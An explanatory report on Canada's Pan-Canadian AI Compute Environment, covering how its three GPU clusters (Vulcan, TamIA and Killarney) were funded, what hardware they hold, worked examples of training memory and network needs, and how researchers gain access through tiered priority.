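# The Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment and the GPU clusters of Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute

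## How Canada came to fund dedicated AI clusters, 2017 to 2024

The Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE) is a set of three publicly funded computing clusters for academic research in artificial intelligence. Vulcan in Edmonton is partnered with Amii, TamIA in Québec City with Mila, and Killarney in Toronto with the Vector Institute. The federal government set aside $40 million for dedicated AI computing under its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, and provinces and other partners also contributed money. The clusters opened between March and June 2025. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

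### GPUs, nodes and clusters

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU works on thousands of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few. A cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so that researchers can use them as one machine. When a model is too big for one GPU's memory, or would take months to train on one GPU, researchers split the job across many GPUs and often across many nodes. Université Laval, for example, planned TamIA as 75 servers with a total of 38,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 gigabytes in a standard desktop computer.

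By 2023 GPUs were hard to get. Hemmadi (2023), in *‘To compete, you must compute’*, reported that the computation needed to train large models had doubled about every ten months between 2015 and early 2022. Foteini Agrafioti, who ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research unit, told Hemmadi that job candidates with doctorates first asked how many GPUs the unit had. The bank could buy its own, but Elissa Strome, who directs the AI strategy at CIFAR, the research organisation that leads it, said Canadian academics lacked the facilities "to do generative AI on the same scale that OpenAI does". She considered this a safety problem as well as a scientific one, because independent researchers help check that companies develop and deploy the technology safely. Researchers could rent GPUs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all offered them credits, but demand was soaring and affordable access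 was scarce.

Forty million dollars could buy machines on which AI work had priority, though not at OpenAI's scale. The general national clusters serve every discipline, so AI researchers there compete with climate scientists, aerospace engineers and biomedical labs.

### The organisations

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has led the strategy since 2017. Its main program, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, supports researchers affiliated with the three institutes. The program has recruited or retained more than 140 of them, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026).

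Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, began in 2002 as a machine-learning centre set up by the province and the University of Alberta. It became an independent non-profit in 2017, according to Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is in Montréal, but its PAICE cluster is on a campus in Québec City. The Vector Institute is a non-profit that works with partner universities but admits no students and grants no degrees. It started in March 2017 with funding commitments of $135 million over five years. Garth Gibson, its chief executive in 2021, recalled in Research Money's *As federal budget doubles down on AI funding* that at the outset "there was no organization, there was no building".

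Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department that funds the strategy. It pays the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (the Alliance), which supports the clusters. The Alliance is a federally funded non-profit, incorporated in 2019, that coordinates national research computing. Calcul Québec and Compute Ontario are the regional organisations for research computing in their provinces, and both belong to the PAICE coalition. The University of Alberta houses Vulcan, Université Laval houses TamIA and the University of Toronto houses Killarney.

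### The strategy and its $40 million

Ottawa launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 with $125 million for the first five years. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists three parts to that phase: the chairs, the institutes, and CIFAR's national programs of research and training. There was no separate line for computing. (The Alliance dates the strategy to 2018. ISED and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada both give 2017, and since the $125 million came from the 2017 budget, that is the better date.)

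Computing entered with the second phase. Budget 2021 offered up to $443.8 million over ten years, and CAP's *Proposed 2021 federal budget*, a page of the Canadian Association of Physicists, reproduces the breakdown:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commercialising AI research | $185 million |
| Attracting and keeping academic talent, through CIFAR | $162.2 million |
| CIFAR's research and training programs | $48 million |
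| Dedicated computing capacity | $40 million |
| Technical standards for AI | $8.6 million |

Computing thus received about nine cents of each dollar, spread over five years from 2022–23.

The budget set aside the $40 million for "researchers at the national artificial intelligence institutes in Edmonton, Toronto, and Montréal". The University of Alberta (2021) also understood it at the time as extra capacity for the three institutes. But when François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister of innovation, announced the launch of the second phase on 22 June 2022, the Government of Canada (2022) described the same $40 million more broadly, as dedicated computing "for AI researchers across Canada".

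ISED signed its agreement with the Alliance on 28 September 2022, and it runs to the end of March 2027. Proposal Forge's *Digital Research Alliance of Canada*, a commercial copy of the federal grant record, lists the value as $39 million, slightly less than the budgeted amount. It gives the purpose as acquiring and operating AI infrastructure.

### PAICE takes shape, slowly

The partners established PAICE in 2023. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE)* lists three objectives. They are to provide dedicated computing for research teams affiliated with the institutes and for other researchers in Canada who apply AI methods; to significantly increase the specialised capacity and services open to AI researchers, in line with the national plan for research computing; and to demonstrate benefits for the broader research community. The institutes'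 researchers were to have priority and everyone else using AI in research was to have general access, which partly satisfied both readings of the $40 million.

Under the original plan, the partners were to choose all three systems by the middle of 2023. That step ran 1.75 years late, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). Most of the other steps (the calls for bids, the preparation of the data centres, the security framework and hiring) ran between one and two years late. The evaluation attributed the main delays to procurement, where many parties had to agree and equipment was scarce. Integrating the systems and deciding how to divide the GPUs also took longer than planned. The institutes wanted the machines quickly, while the Alliance and ISED wanted further steps to ensure coordination and fairness across the country. People interviewed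 for the evaluation complained that nobody had explained those steps, or how long approvals would take, in advance.

The change of wording seems to explain some of this. A cluster bought for three institutes needs their agreement, but a national one also needs rules for everyone else. The partners were still writing those rules after the date by which they had planned to have machines.

ISED's agreement allowed the Digital Research Alliance of Canada to spend $618,628 on PAICE in 2022–23, but the Alliance spent none of it. Its audited accounts show about $1.4 million of AI computing expenses in the following year and $21.5 million in the year to March 2025. The Alliance had therefore spent more than half of the $40 million by the time the first cluster opened, nearly all of it in the previous twelve months.

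Large language models had meanwhile increased demand for GPUs, and stakeholders had come to regard PAICE, in the evaluators' words, as a "temporary stop-gap measure". That fairly describes what $40 million could do by 2025, but it would have seemed odd in 2021, when the same sum was the federal plan for AI computing.

### Who paid for each cluster

TamIA is the only one of the three clusters with a published funding breakdown. On 26 March 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) announced $9.6 million of the $40 million to help Université Laval buy the cluster, and Québec committed $6.4 million, for a total of $16 million. When the university launched the cluster a year later, it put the total at $21.6 million: $13 million from the federal government, the same $6.4 million from Québec and $2.2 million from partners.

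Neither announcement explains why the federal share rose by $3.4 million. ISED and the Alliance amended their funding agreement in July 2024, between the two announcements, but the Alliance's accounts record the amendment without its terms. The partners may also have divided the agreement's $39 million evenly among the three sites, which would give each exactly $13 million, but that is only a guess without figures for the other two clusters.

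The Alliance names four funders of PAICE as a whole: ISED, Québec's economy ministry, the Government of Alberta and the Vector Institute. Alberta's contribution presumably went to Vulcan and the Vector Institute's to Killarney. No public source gives either amount, or the federal share of either machine. Ontario is not on the list, even though Killarney is in Toronto, but the province helps fund the Vector Institute, so some provincial money may have reached the cluster that way.

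### The case that Canada lacked compute

*Can Canada Compute?* (Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, 2024), the most detailed public argument that Canada was short of computing power, came out in the same month as the Laval announcement. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen wrote it for the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and found that Canada had the least publicly available computing capacity in the G7, half that of the United Kingdom, the next lowest.

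Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the number of arithmetic steps on decimal numbers that a machine can do each second. One petaFLOPS is a million billion FLOPS. They added up the tested speeds of large supercomputers in each country as of November 2023, then adjusted the totals for population and the size of the economy.

| Country | PetaFLOPS | Multiple of Canada's total | Multiple per person | Multiple adjusted for GDP |
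|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,726 | 90.4 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Japan | 670 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Italy | 352 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Germany | 256 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| France | 173 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 82 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Canada | 41 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Canada comes last in every column, so its ranking does not depend on which measure is used. The well-known claim that Canada had half as much compute as Britain is less robust, because Britain was only about a fifth ahead per person.

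The Canadian total of 41 petaFLOPS comes from ten entries on a list of supercomputers. Four were machines of Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency, and supplied about half of the total. One belonged to a software company. The other five were university systems with 18 petaFLOPS between them, and two of those were parts of a single cluster, Cedar, at Simon Fraser University. The capacity relevant to academic groups was therefore less than half the total, and it was lower still for AI, since only three of the university systems had the right hardware. The count also excluded the commercial data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran in Canada, where anyone with enough money could rent GPUs, so it is a better measure of public research machines than of all the AI computing in the country.

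Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen estimated how long it would take to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. All ten Canadian entries working together would need about 100 days, and the university systems alone would need six months. Frontier, a research supercomputer in the United States, would need less than four days. No Canadian university was planning to commit all its machines for six months, and few academic projects need a model that size, but the comparison shows that work that had been state-of-the-art four years earlier was still out of practical reach.

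In February 2023 the OECD had already urged governments to measure how much computing capacity they had and how much they needed. Celine Caira, who led that work, told Hemmadi that making an AI strategy without such a count was like planning public health without knowing the number of hospital beds. By November 2023 Britain, next to last in the Dais ranking, had announced £300 million (about $506 million) for two supercomputers, more than twelve times the Canadian budget line.

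Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen wanted Ottawa to act fast, and not only by expanding PAICE. They set out three options: buy or subsidise time on commercial clouds (the quickest), buy capacity jointly with trading partners, or build supercomputers at home. They doubted that full self-sufficiency in AI computing was possible for Canada or worth the cost, and they called the benefits for the wider economy speculative. They criticised existing policy mainly for giving companies nothing, since the $40 million was for researchers.

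Since then, Canada has opened the three PAICE clusters and promised $2 billion for AI computing in Budget 2024. By November 2026, it had also pledged 500 megawatts of domestic capacity (Nichols, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*) and a $1 billion fund to help pay for computing from Canadian-owned providers (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*).

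## The three clusters and what they can do, 2025 to 2026

The first PAICE cluster to open was TamIA, on 31 March 2025, followed by Vulcan on 15 April and Killarney on 9 June. Together they have 2,068 Nvidia GPUs. Of these, 1,680 are L40S cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The other 388 are H100s and H200s, which have more memory and which Nvidia designed for large AI models.

| Cluster | GPU nodes | GPUs | Memory per GPU | Network per node | Network per GPU | Shared storage |
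|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamIA, H100 nodes | 53 | 212 | 80 GB | 800 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | size not listed |
| TamIA, H200 nodes | 12 | 96 | 141 GB | 1,600 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | same system |
| Vulcan, L40S nodes | 252 | 1,008 | 48 GB | 100 Gb/s | 25 Gb/s | about 5 PB |
| Killarney, L40S nodes | 168 | 672 | 48 GB | 100 Gb/s | 25 Gb/s | 1.7 PB |
| Killarney, H100 nodes | 10 | 80 | 80 GB | 400 Gb/s | 50 Gb/s | same system |

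Memory is measured in gigabytes (GB) and network speed in gigabits per second (Gb/s). A byte is eight bits, so a 100 Gb/s network carries at most 12.5 GB a second. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

### Opening, growth and siting

The April 2025 version of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *TamIA* lists 22 GPU nodes with four H100s each, or 88 GPUs, and four nodes without GPUs. These 26 nodes were about a third of the 75 servers that Université Laval had planned for the TamIA cluster. A year later, the cluster had 73 servers and three and a half times as many GPUs (212 H100s and 96 H200s), according to the University of Alberta's *TamIA*, an April 2026 copy of the Alliance's documentation. Mila's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment Clusters* confirms that TamIA has both types of GPU but does not give the number of nodes.

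The H200s also came with more ordinary server memory than planned. Université Laval had planned for 38,000 gigabytes, or about 512 gigabytes for each of 75 servers. The H200 servers each have twice that, so the cluster's 73 servers now have about 43,500 gigabytes in total.

Université Laval put TamIA in the silo of a former Van de Graaff accelerator, a machine that used very high voltages to speed up charged particles. The silo had already housed an older supercomputer, Colosse, and TamIA uses the same energy-efficient design, which captures heat from the servers and warms other campus buildings with it. The university compares the heat to the energy needs of 140 homes. The GPUs alone could produce a good part of that, since 308 of them at their rated 700 watts draw about 216 kilowatts. (The university places the silo in its Alexandre-Vachon building and Mila places it in the Alexandre-Pouliot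 building. The university presumably knows its own campus.)

Vulcan also grew from its first published design. An early draft page from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada listed 202 nodes and 808 GPUs. The Alliance's current page, *Vulcan*, lists 252 nodes and 1,008 GPUs, all of the same model. Vulcan's nodes communicate over Ethernet, the usual standard for office and data-centre networks, with an addition called RoCE that lets one server read or write another's memory directly. TamIA and Killarney use InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

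Killarney is the only one of the three clusters that mixes L40S cards with H100s. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Killarney* calls the L40S nodes "standard" compute and the H100 nodes "performance" compute. Each H100 node has 2,048 gigabytes of system memory, four times as much as an L40S node, and its network connection is four times as fast.

Storage varies more than one would expect from the GPU counts. Killarney's shared storage is all flash, which is fast, but it has only a third of the capacity of Vulcan's, which combines flash with hard disks. Local disks matter too, because Mila advises its researchers to copy their data onto the node at the start of a job. Each TamIA node has a 7.68-terabyte drive for this, while Killarney's L40S nodes have 350 gigabytes, too little for many collections of video or medical images. Vulcan and Killarney back up home and project directories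 daily, but TamIA still had no backups in April 2026. The Alliance first expected to start backing up TamIA's home directories in summer 2025, then moved the date to spring 2026.

### Why a count of GPUs misleads

Vulcan has more than three times as many GPUs as TamIA, but TamIA is much better for training a large model because of the memory on each GPU, the links between GPUs in the same node and the network between nodes.

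The Digital Research Alliance of Canada stopped treating all GPUs as equal in 2024 and now rates each model in reference GPU units (RGUs). Under the formula in its *Allocations and compute scheduling*, speed with 32-bit numbers counts for 40% of the score, speed with 16-bit numbers for 40% and memory for 20%. The Alliance set the 40-gigabyte A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at 4.0 units, and an H100 scores about 12.2.

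Mila's figures for Vulcan equate 850 units with 82 L40S cards, or about 10.4 each. On this scale an L40S is worth 85% of an H100, and the clusters compare as follows:

- Vulcan has about 10,400 units.
- Killarney has about 7,900.
- TamIA has about 3,900, assuming that an H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and differs only in memory.

The scale is reasonable for dividing machines among many disciplines, but a poor guide to how well they train large models. AI software mostly uses 16-bit numbers, so 40% of the score reflects arithmetic that matters less for it. Memory counts for only 20%, and the Alliance gives no weight to how quickly GPUs exchange data.

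That exchange matters most when researchers split a model over several GPUs, which must then pass intermediate results to one another many times in every training step. TamIA's GPUs do this over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs in a node. The L40S has no NVLink, as Michigan State University's *The HPCC's GPU Resources* notes, so its data travels over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a server and its add-in cards. NVLink is also far faster than any of the networks between nodes. Mila's *Node profile description* gives a speed of 600 gigabytes a second between GPUs in its older A100 systems, dozens of times what Vulcan's network can carry. It is therefore better to keep a model inside one node if it fits.

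### A worked example

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters. For each parameter, the GPUs must hold:

- 2 bytes for the working copy;
- 2 bytes for the gradient, the number that indicates how to adjust the parameter;
- 4 bytes for the exact copy;
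- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam, the usual method of adjustment, needs.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 gigabytes. Dividing by the memory of each GPU gives the smallest number that could hold the model:

| Model size | Memory needed | L40S | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
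| 70 billion parameters | 1,120 GB | 24 | 14 | 8 |

These are minimums, because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each calculation. Fourteen H100s have exactly 1,120 gigabytes, which leaves no room for activations, and eight H200s leave only 8 gigabytes.

The smaller model fits in one node on any of the three clusters, and on a single GPU in a TamIA H200 node. The larger model takes up at least six nodes on Vulcan, so the GPUs have to pass intermediate results over both PCIe and the 100 Gb/s network. On TamIA, which gives each job whole nodes, it needs four H100 nodes or, to leave some room for activations, two H200 nodes. Killarney could hold it on two of its ten H100 nodes. Researchers can reduce the memory needed, for instance by moving some of the data to ordinary server memory or by training only a small share of the parameters, but the first slows training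 and the second limits what the model can learn.

Running a finished model takes much less memory than training one, only about 2 bytes per parameter plus some working space. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and fits comfortably on one L40S. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least three L40S cards, all in one Vulcan node. Vulcan's large stock of cheaper GPUs is a sensible purchase for testing existing models, which makes up much of academic work.

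The network becomes important when a group wants to train faster. Suppose that several nodes each hold a full copy of the 7-billion-parameter model and work on different pieces of the training data. After every step they have to average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. At 2 bytes per parameter the gradients come to 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. Sending them once takes:

- about 1.1 seconds at 100 Gb/s, the speed of a Vulcan node;
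- 0.28 seconds at 400 Gb/s, the speed of a Killarney H100 node;
- 0.14 seconds at 800 Gb/s, the speed of a TamIA H100 node.

A training run can have 100,000 steps, over which the transfers add up to 31 hours on Vulcan and about 4 hours on TamIA. The delay in a real run can be longer, because common ways of averaging gradients send nearly twice as much data. Good software partly reduces the delay by sending some gradients while the GPUs are still calculating others. The ratio between the two networks remains eight to one.

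TamIA is thus the cluster for training across many GPUs, and the obvious choice for models with tens of billions of parameters. Vulcan is best for many separate jobs that each fit on one to four GPUs, such as training a small model hundreds of times with different settings, adapting an existing model or running experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Virginia Tech's *ARC Cluster GPU Selection Guide* similarly recommends the L40S for mixed and medium-scale work and the H200 for large-scale training. Killarney can do both, within limits. A group can develop a model on its L40S cards and move to its H100s when the model outgrows them, but there are only 80 H100s, and each has a quarter of the network capacity of a GPU on TamIA.

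### Comparison with the general national clusters

Canada renewed its general research clusters in the same year, and they have more high-end GPUs than PAICE. Trillium, at the University of Toronto, opened on 7 August 2025 with 252 H100s, according to SciNet's *The Trillium supercomputer*. (SciNet, the university's supercomputing centre, also helps manage Killarney.) Nibi, at the University of Waterloo, opened a week earlier with 288 H100s, as the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Nibi* records. Together they have 540 H100s, while all of PAICE has 292 H100s and 96 H200s. Rorqual, also a general cluster, has another 372 H100s, according to the University of Alberta's copy of its specifications.

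PAICE has more than twice as many GPUs as those three clusters together, but not more than all the general clusters, which also include Fir and Narval. Its advantage is that it is reserved for AI work, and the L40S limits its use for other work. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, which the H200 can handle, but Michigan State University lists 32 bits as the highest precision of the L40S. Vulcan's L40S GPUs would therefore be of little use to a climate modeller, even one with an account.

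The general clusters differ from one another as much as the PAICE machines do. Each GPU node on Trillium has four H100s and an 800 Gb/s connection, the same as on TamIA, and SciNet intends the machine for large parallel jobs. Nibi's H100 nodes each have eight GPUs sharing a 200 Gb/s connection. This works out to 25 Gb/s per GPU, no more than the L40S cards get on Vulcan, although NVLink joins the eight GPUs within each node. About half of Nibi's GPU nodes split their H100s into smaller units, down to an eighth of the computing power and 10 gigabytes of memory, so that several small jobs can run on one GPU. Nibi may therefore suit small experiments, while a model that fills 16 GPUs would be better suited to TamIA or Trillium.

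Both general clusters also have much more storage, 29 petabytes on Trillium and 25 on Nibi, though it has to hold data from every discipline. Two more AI clusters were due in 2026. SciNet (2025) expected one in Toronto in the first half of the year, with money from the sovereign compute strategy. Université Laval (2026) expected the other, built with Mila and the Vector Institute, to be fully running by the autumn.

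### The institutes' own clusters

Mila and the Vector Institute had clusters of their own before PAICE, and both kept them. Mila's is large. The nodes it listed in August 2026 add up to 1,020 GPUs, more than three times as many as TamIA has, but a comparison by number is again misleading:

| GPU in Mila's own cluster | Number | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 8000 | 408 | 48 GB |
| L40S | 364 | 48 GB |
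| A100 | 168 | 40 or 80 GB |
| V100 | 56 | 32 GB |
| H100 | 16 | 80 GB |
| A6000 | 8 | 48 GB |

Two-fifths of the cards are RTX 8000s, which are two generations older than the L40S, and there are only 16 H100s. Mila's researchers can do everyday work on the cluster and go elsewhere for bigger jobs. Mila's *Digital Research Alliance of Canada Clusters* recommends the Alliance's machines for experiments that involve many jobs, several GPUs or several nodes. TamIA gave Mila the large block of fast GPUs on a fast network that it had lacked.

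Vector Institute researchers have a private cluster of older GPUs, Bon Echo, as well as Killarney. The Vector Institute's *Killarney User Guide For Vector Researchers* (2025) was meant to help people move their work from the institute's existing cluster, then called Vaughan, and described Killarney as an upgrade. Vaughan had A40 and A100 GPUs on a 50 Gb/s network, half the speed of Killarney's slower nodes. The institute then renamed Vaughan Bon Echo and modernised it. The institute's *Accessing the Bon Echo cluster (updated January 2026)* (2026) describes new login nodes, a new operating system and a reorganised file system. In January only the nodes with RTX 6000 cards were ready, and the institute planned to convert the A40 and A100 nodes in mid-February.

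Amii appears to depend more on its PAICE machine, Vulcan. Amii's guide for cluster users takes Vulcan as the main example and mentions no separate local cluster.

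## Who runs the clusters and who gets time on them

Each institute runs its cluster with a university or a regional computing organisation. Amii and the University of Alberta Research Computing Group operate Vulcan, Mila and Calcul Québec manage TamIA, and the Vector Institute and SciNet manage Killarney. The Alliance provides the services the three clusters share, including user accounts and technical support.

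### The division of work

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says the institutes manage PAICE with the host universities and regional organisations. The Alliance's job is to make the three separately run clusters work as parts of one national system. It supplies accounts, common software, a shared approach to security and the national helpdesk. Someone who has used a general cluster can therefore use the same programs and similar commands on Killarney. The Vector Institute refers Killarney users with technical problems to the Alliance's support address.

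The partners had agreed on the outline of this arrangement by November 2022. Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE) Operating Plan* (2022), a steering committee would set common standards, teams at the three sites would buy the equipment, and the institutes and host universities would hire system administrators and support staff. The sites evidently kept some control over daily operation, since their limits on job length and internet access differ a good deal.

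CIFAR is one of the partners that lead PAICE, but it does not operate any of the machines. Holders of its chairs have the highest priority for time on them.

The 2022 projections also give some idea of the clusters' running costs. The partners expected PAICE to need about $65 million by March 2027, more than the $40 million federal budget line, so the total presumably included money from the provinces and other partners. About $14.7 million was for 2025–26 and $13 million for 2026–27. The partners still planned to have the machines by 2023, so much of this later money was probably for staff, electricity and upgrades, though the plan has no breakdown for those years.

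### From an account to a running job

A researcher gets onto a PAICE cluster in four steps:

1. Register in CCDB, the Alliance's account database. Students and staff need a sponsor, usually their professor, to approve the registration. Everyone also sets up a cryptographic key and a second login factor, such as a phone.
2. Request access to the particular cluster in CCDB. On TamIA this can take up to an hour to go through.
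3. Join an AIP project, an account with a name that begins "aip-". A principal investigator, the professor who leads a research group, holds the project. The institutes grant projects to their own affiliates, and other professors apply through a form for general access. The professor then adds the members of the group.
4. Log in and submit a job.

A job consists of a script and a request that specifies the AIP project, the number of GPUs, the amount of memory and the time. Slurm, the scheduling program on the clusters, puts the request in a queue and starts the job when its turn comes and suitable GPUs are free. Slurm uses the project name to look up the group's priority. Mila warns its researchers that their accounts for the general clusters do not work on PAICE.

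Professors control who can use the clusters. A doctoral student with an Alliance account can log in to Killarney but cannot run anything until a professor with an AIP project adds the student to that project.

### Fair share and the four tiers

A group's fair share is the scheduler's target for how much of the cluster the group uses over time. Suppose groups A and B each have a target of 2%, and in recent weeks A used 4% of the cluster and B used 1%. If both submit the same job today, B's job goes first. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC FAQ*, past use gradually counts for less, so A recovers its priority after some weeks of lighter use.

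Under this system, groups can use GPUs that others leave idle, so a group can run far above its target when the cluster is quiet. Even a group with a large target may have to wait when all the GPUs are busy. Mila therefore tells its researchers to think of an allocation as a weight in the queue, not a maximum.

On PAICE, the target depends on the professor's position. The University of Alberta Research Computing Group's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* describes four tiers, each with a fixed percentage that the scheduler divides equally among the tier's projects. The table applies those percentages to Vulcan's 1,008 GPUs, with invented numbers of projects to show how the division works.

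| Tier | Share | Target on Vulcan | Projects (invented) | Target per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and equivalents | 45% | 454 GPUs | 30 | 15.1 GPUs |
| 2. Faculty affiliates of the institutes | 40% | 403 GPUs | 60 | 6.7 GPUs |
| 3. Other faculty in AI programs | 10% | 101 GPUs | 50 | 2.0 GPUs |
| 4. Faculty applying AI in other fields | 5% | 50 GPUs | 100 | 0.5 GPUs |

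A chair's group therefore has a target 30 times that of a group that applies AI to, for example, medical images. Half a GPU still provides 4,380 GPU-hours over a year, enough to use a whole four-GPU node for about six weeks.

Each tier's percentage is fixed, so a project's target depends on how many projects are in its tier. An affiliate's target is higher than a chair's whenever affiliates have fewer than eight-ninths as many projects as the chairs. If Vulcan had only 20 affiliates' projects, for example, each would have a target of about 20 GPUs. If the Alliance admitted a thousand more professors from outside the institutes, only the targets in their own tier would fall, although the chairs would find less idle time to use beyond their targets.

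The Vector Institute's membership gives a more realistic estimate for Killarney. The institute had 41 chairs and 136 faculty affiliates in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual report 2025-26*. If each had one project and nobody else belonged to their tiers, a chair's target would be about 8 of the cluster's 752 GPUs and an affiliate's about 2. The institute also has 16 faculty members who are not chairs. If they count as "equivalents", which the published rules do not define, the target in the chairs' tier would drop to about 6.

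### Mila's place on the three clusters

A professor's tier can change from one cluster to the next. Mila's researchers belong by default to the top two tiers on TamIA, but on the other institutes' machines they count as ordinary AI faculty. Mila lists these allocations from 7 April 2026 to spring 2027:

| Cluster | Default tier for Mila researchers | Reference GPU units | GPU equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
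| TamIA | 1 and 2 | 1,738 | 143 |
| Killarney | 3 | 794 | 75 |
| Vulcan | 3 | 850 | 82 |

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila therefore has a chair's priority on the cluster in Québec City but not on those in Toronto or Edmonton. With the invented numbers above, that chair's target on Vulcan would be 2 GPUs, compared with 15 for a chair at Amii.

Mila's figures of 75 GPUs on Killarney and 82 on Vulcan probably overstate what its researchers can expect. They are about 10% of Killarney's 752 GPUs and of the 820 that the Digital Research Alliance of Canada listed for Vulcan in September 2025. Both therefore look like the target for the entire tier, which Mila's groups share with AI faculty from the rest of the country. The Vulcan figure also seems out of date, because the cluster now has 1,008 GPUs, and 10% of that is about 101.

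Mila's figure for TamIA, 1,738 reference units, is odder. Mila labels it as the allocation for chairs and affiliates together, who should have 85% of the cluster, or about 270 GPU equivalents. But TamIA has roughly 3,900 units, so 1,738 is only about 45%, which is the share for chairs alone. The 435 processor cores that Mila lists beside it do match 85% of the 512 cores in TamIA's nodes without GPUs. Either Mila used different percentages for the two kinds of hardware, or it calculated the GPU figure when TamIA was much smaller.

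Mila also has 4,000 reference units on four general clusters for the same period, equivalent to 328 H100s. That is more than twice its listed allocation on TamIA. The units come from a system separate from PAICE, in which groups have to apply for time.

### How access widened

The clusters were initially open only to some researchers. In September 2025, five months after Vulcan opened, the Alliance still limited it to Amii-affiliated professors with Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and promised to announce wider access later. In February 2026, Mila's *Extra compute* still described TamIA as a cluster for research institutes in the Québec area.

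By April 2026 TamIA's instructions included the form for general access to PAICE. By August the Digital Research Alliance of Canada described Vulcan as open to all researchers who study AI or apply AI methods. By then Killarney had also opened to researchers in AI programs at Canadian universities and to those who use AI in other fields. Mila's guide is out of date where it introduces PAICE as reserved for the chairs, since it also explains the tier for other faculty.

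Access for "all researchers" is also limited, since the two lower tiers are for faculty with tenure-track appointments at Canadian universities. Postdoctoral fellows and students can work under such a professor's project, but none of the published tiers covers independent researchers, such as those at a non-profit safety organisation. The Alliance lists limited access for people outside academia but does not give the terms.

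### Affiliation and merit

On the general national clusters, groups that need a lot of computing enter the annual Resource Allocation Competition. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* describes a peer-reviewed process with a set template and published evaluation criteria. People who need modest amounts can use a shared pool through the Rapid Access Service without entering the competition, but they get no guaranteed allocation.

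PAICE's 2022 operating plan would have given every eligible researcher some resources on request, as in the Rapid Access Service, and allowed more for researchers whose work had already passed peer review elsewhere. The partners called this a "transparent, merit-based" model and hoped it would reduce work for both applicants and administrators. The tiers still provide some resources on request, but they reward merit only in the sense that a chair is itself a competitive award. The published rules give a professor outside the institutes no way to earn a larger share with an excellent project.

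There are good reasons to favour the institutes' researchers. Budget 2021 set the $40 million aside for them, and the Vector Institute contributed its own money. Canada recruits chairs by offering five years of research funding, which is worth less to someone who cannot train models. A stable target lets them plan work that lasts longer than one annual competition, and nobody has to write or review applications. Outsiders lose less than the percentages suggest, because any time the chairs leave unused goes to whoever is next in the queue.

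The scheme also lets researchers hold chairs through a distant institute. Jeff Clune, Evan Shelhamer and Kelsey Allen are chairs through the Vector Institute in Toronto but work at the University of British Columbia, thousands of kilometres away.

The main objection is that a researcher's title is a crude guide to who needs GPUs. A chair who mostly proves theorems has the same target as one who trains large models, while a promising new professor outside the institutes competes with every other such professor for a tenth of the machine. Faculty who apply AI in other fields have only a twentieth, although the partners set up PAICE partly for them. There may be many of them, since the Digital Research Alliance of Canada supports 26,000 researchers across the disciplines. The system also gives 85% of the priority to people with institute affiliations, which is hard to reconcile with the government's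 broader description of the money in 2022.

Priority for the institutes seems reasonable given where the money came from. Dividing time equally within each tier is harder to defend because it ignores need. A short application for extra time would fix much of that with little extra work. Researchers outside the institutes can also compete for H100s on the general clusters, so a low tier on PAICE does not exclude them from large-scale work.

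### Rules that shape the work

The managers' technical rules affect what people can do almost as much as the tiers:

| Rule | TamIA | Vulcan | Killarney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest job | 24 hours | 7 days | not listed |
| Internet from compute nodes | none without an exception | approved sites only | unrestricted |
| Connections from abroad | none | no restriction listed | none from certain countries |

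TamIA has the strictest job rules. Each job has to use every GPU on its nodes, four on an H100 node or eight on an H200 node, and should last at least an hour unless it is a test. The smallest normal job therefore uses 4 GPU-hours. A researcher whose experiment needs one GPU has to run four experiments at once or leave three GPUs idle. The University of Alberta's copy of the rules also lists a maximum of 1,000 running and waiting jobs per person.

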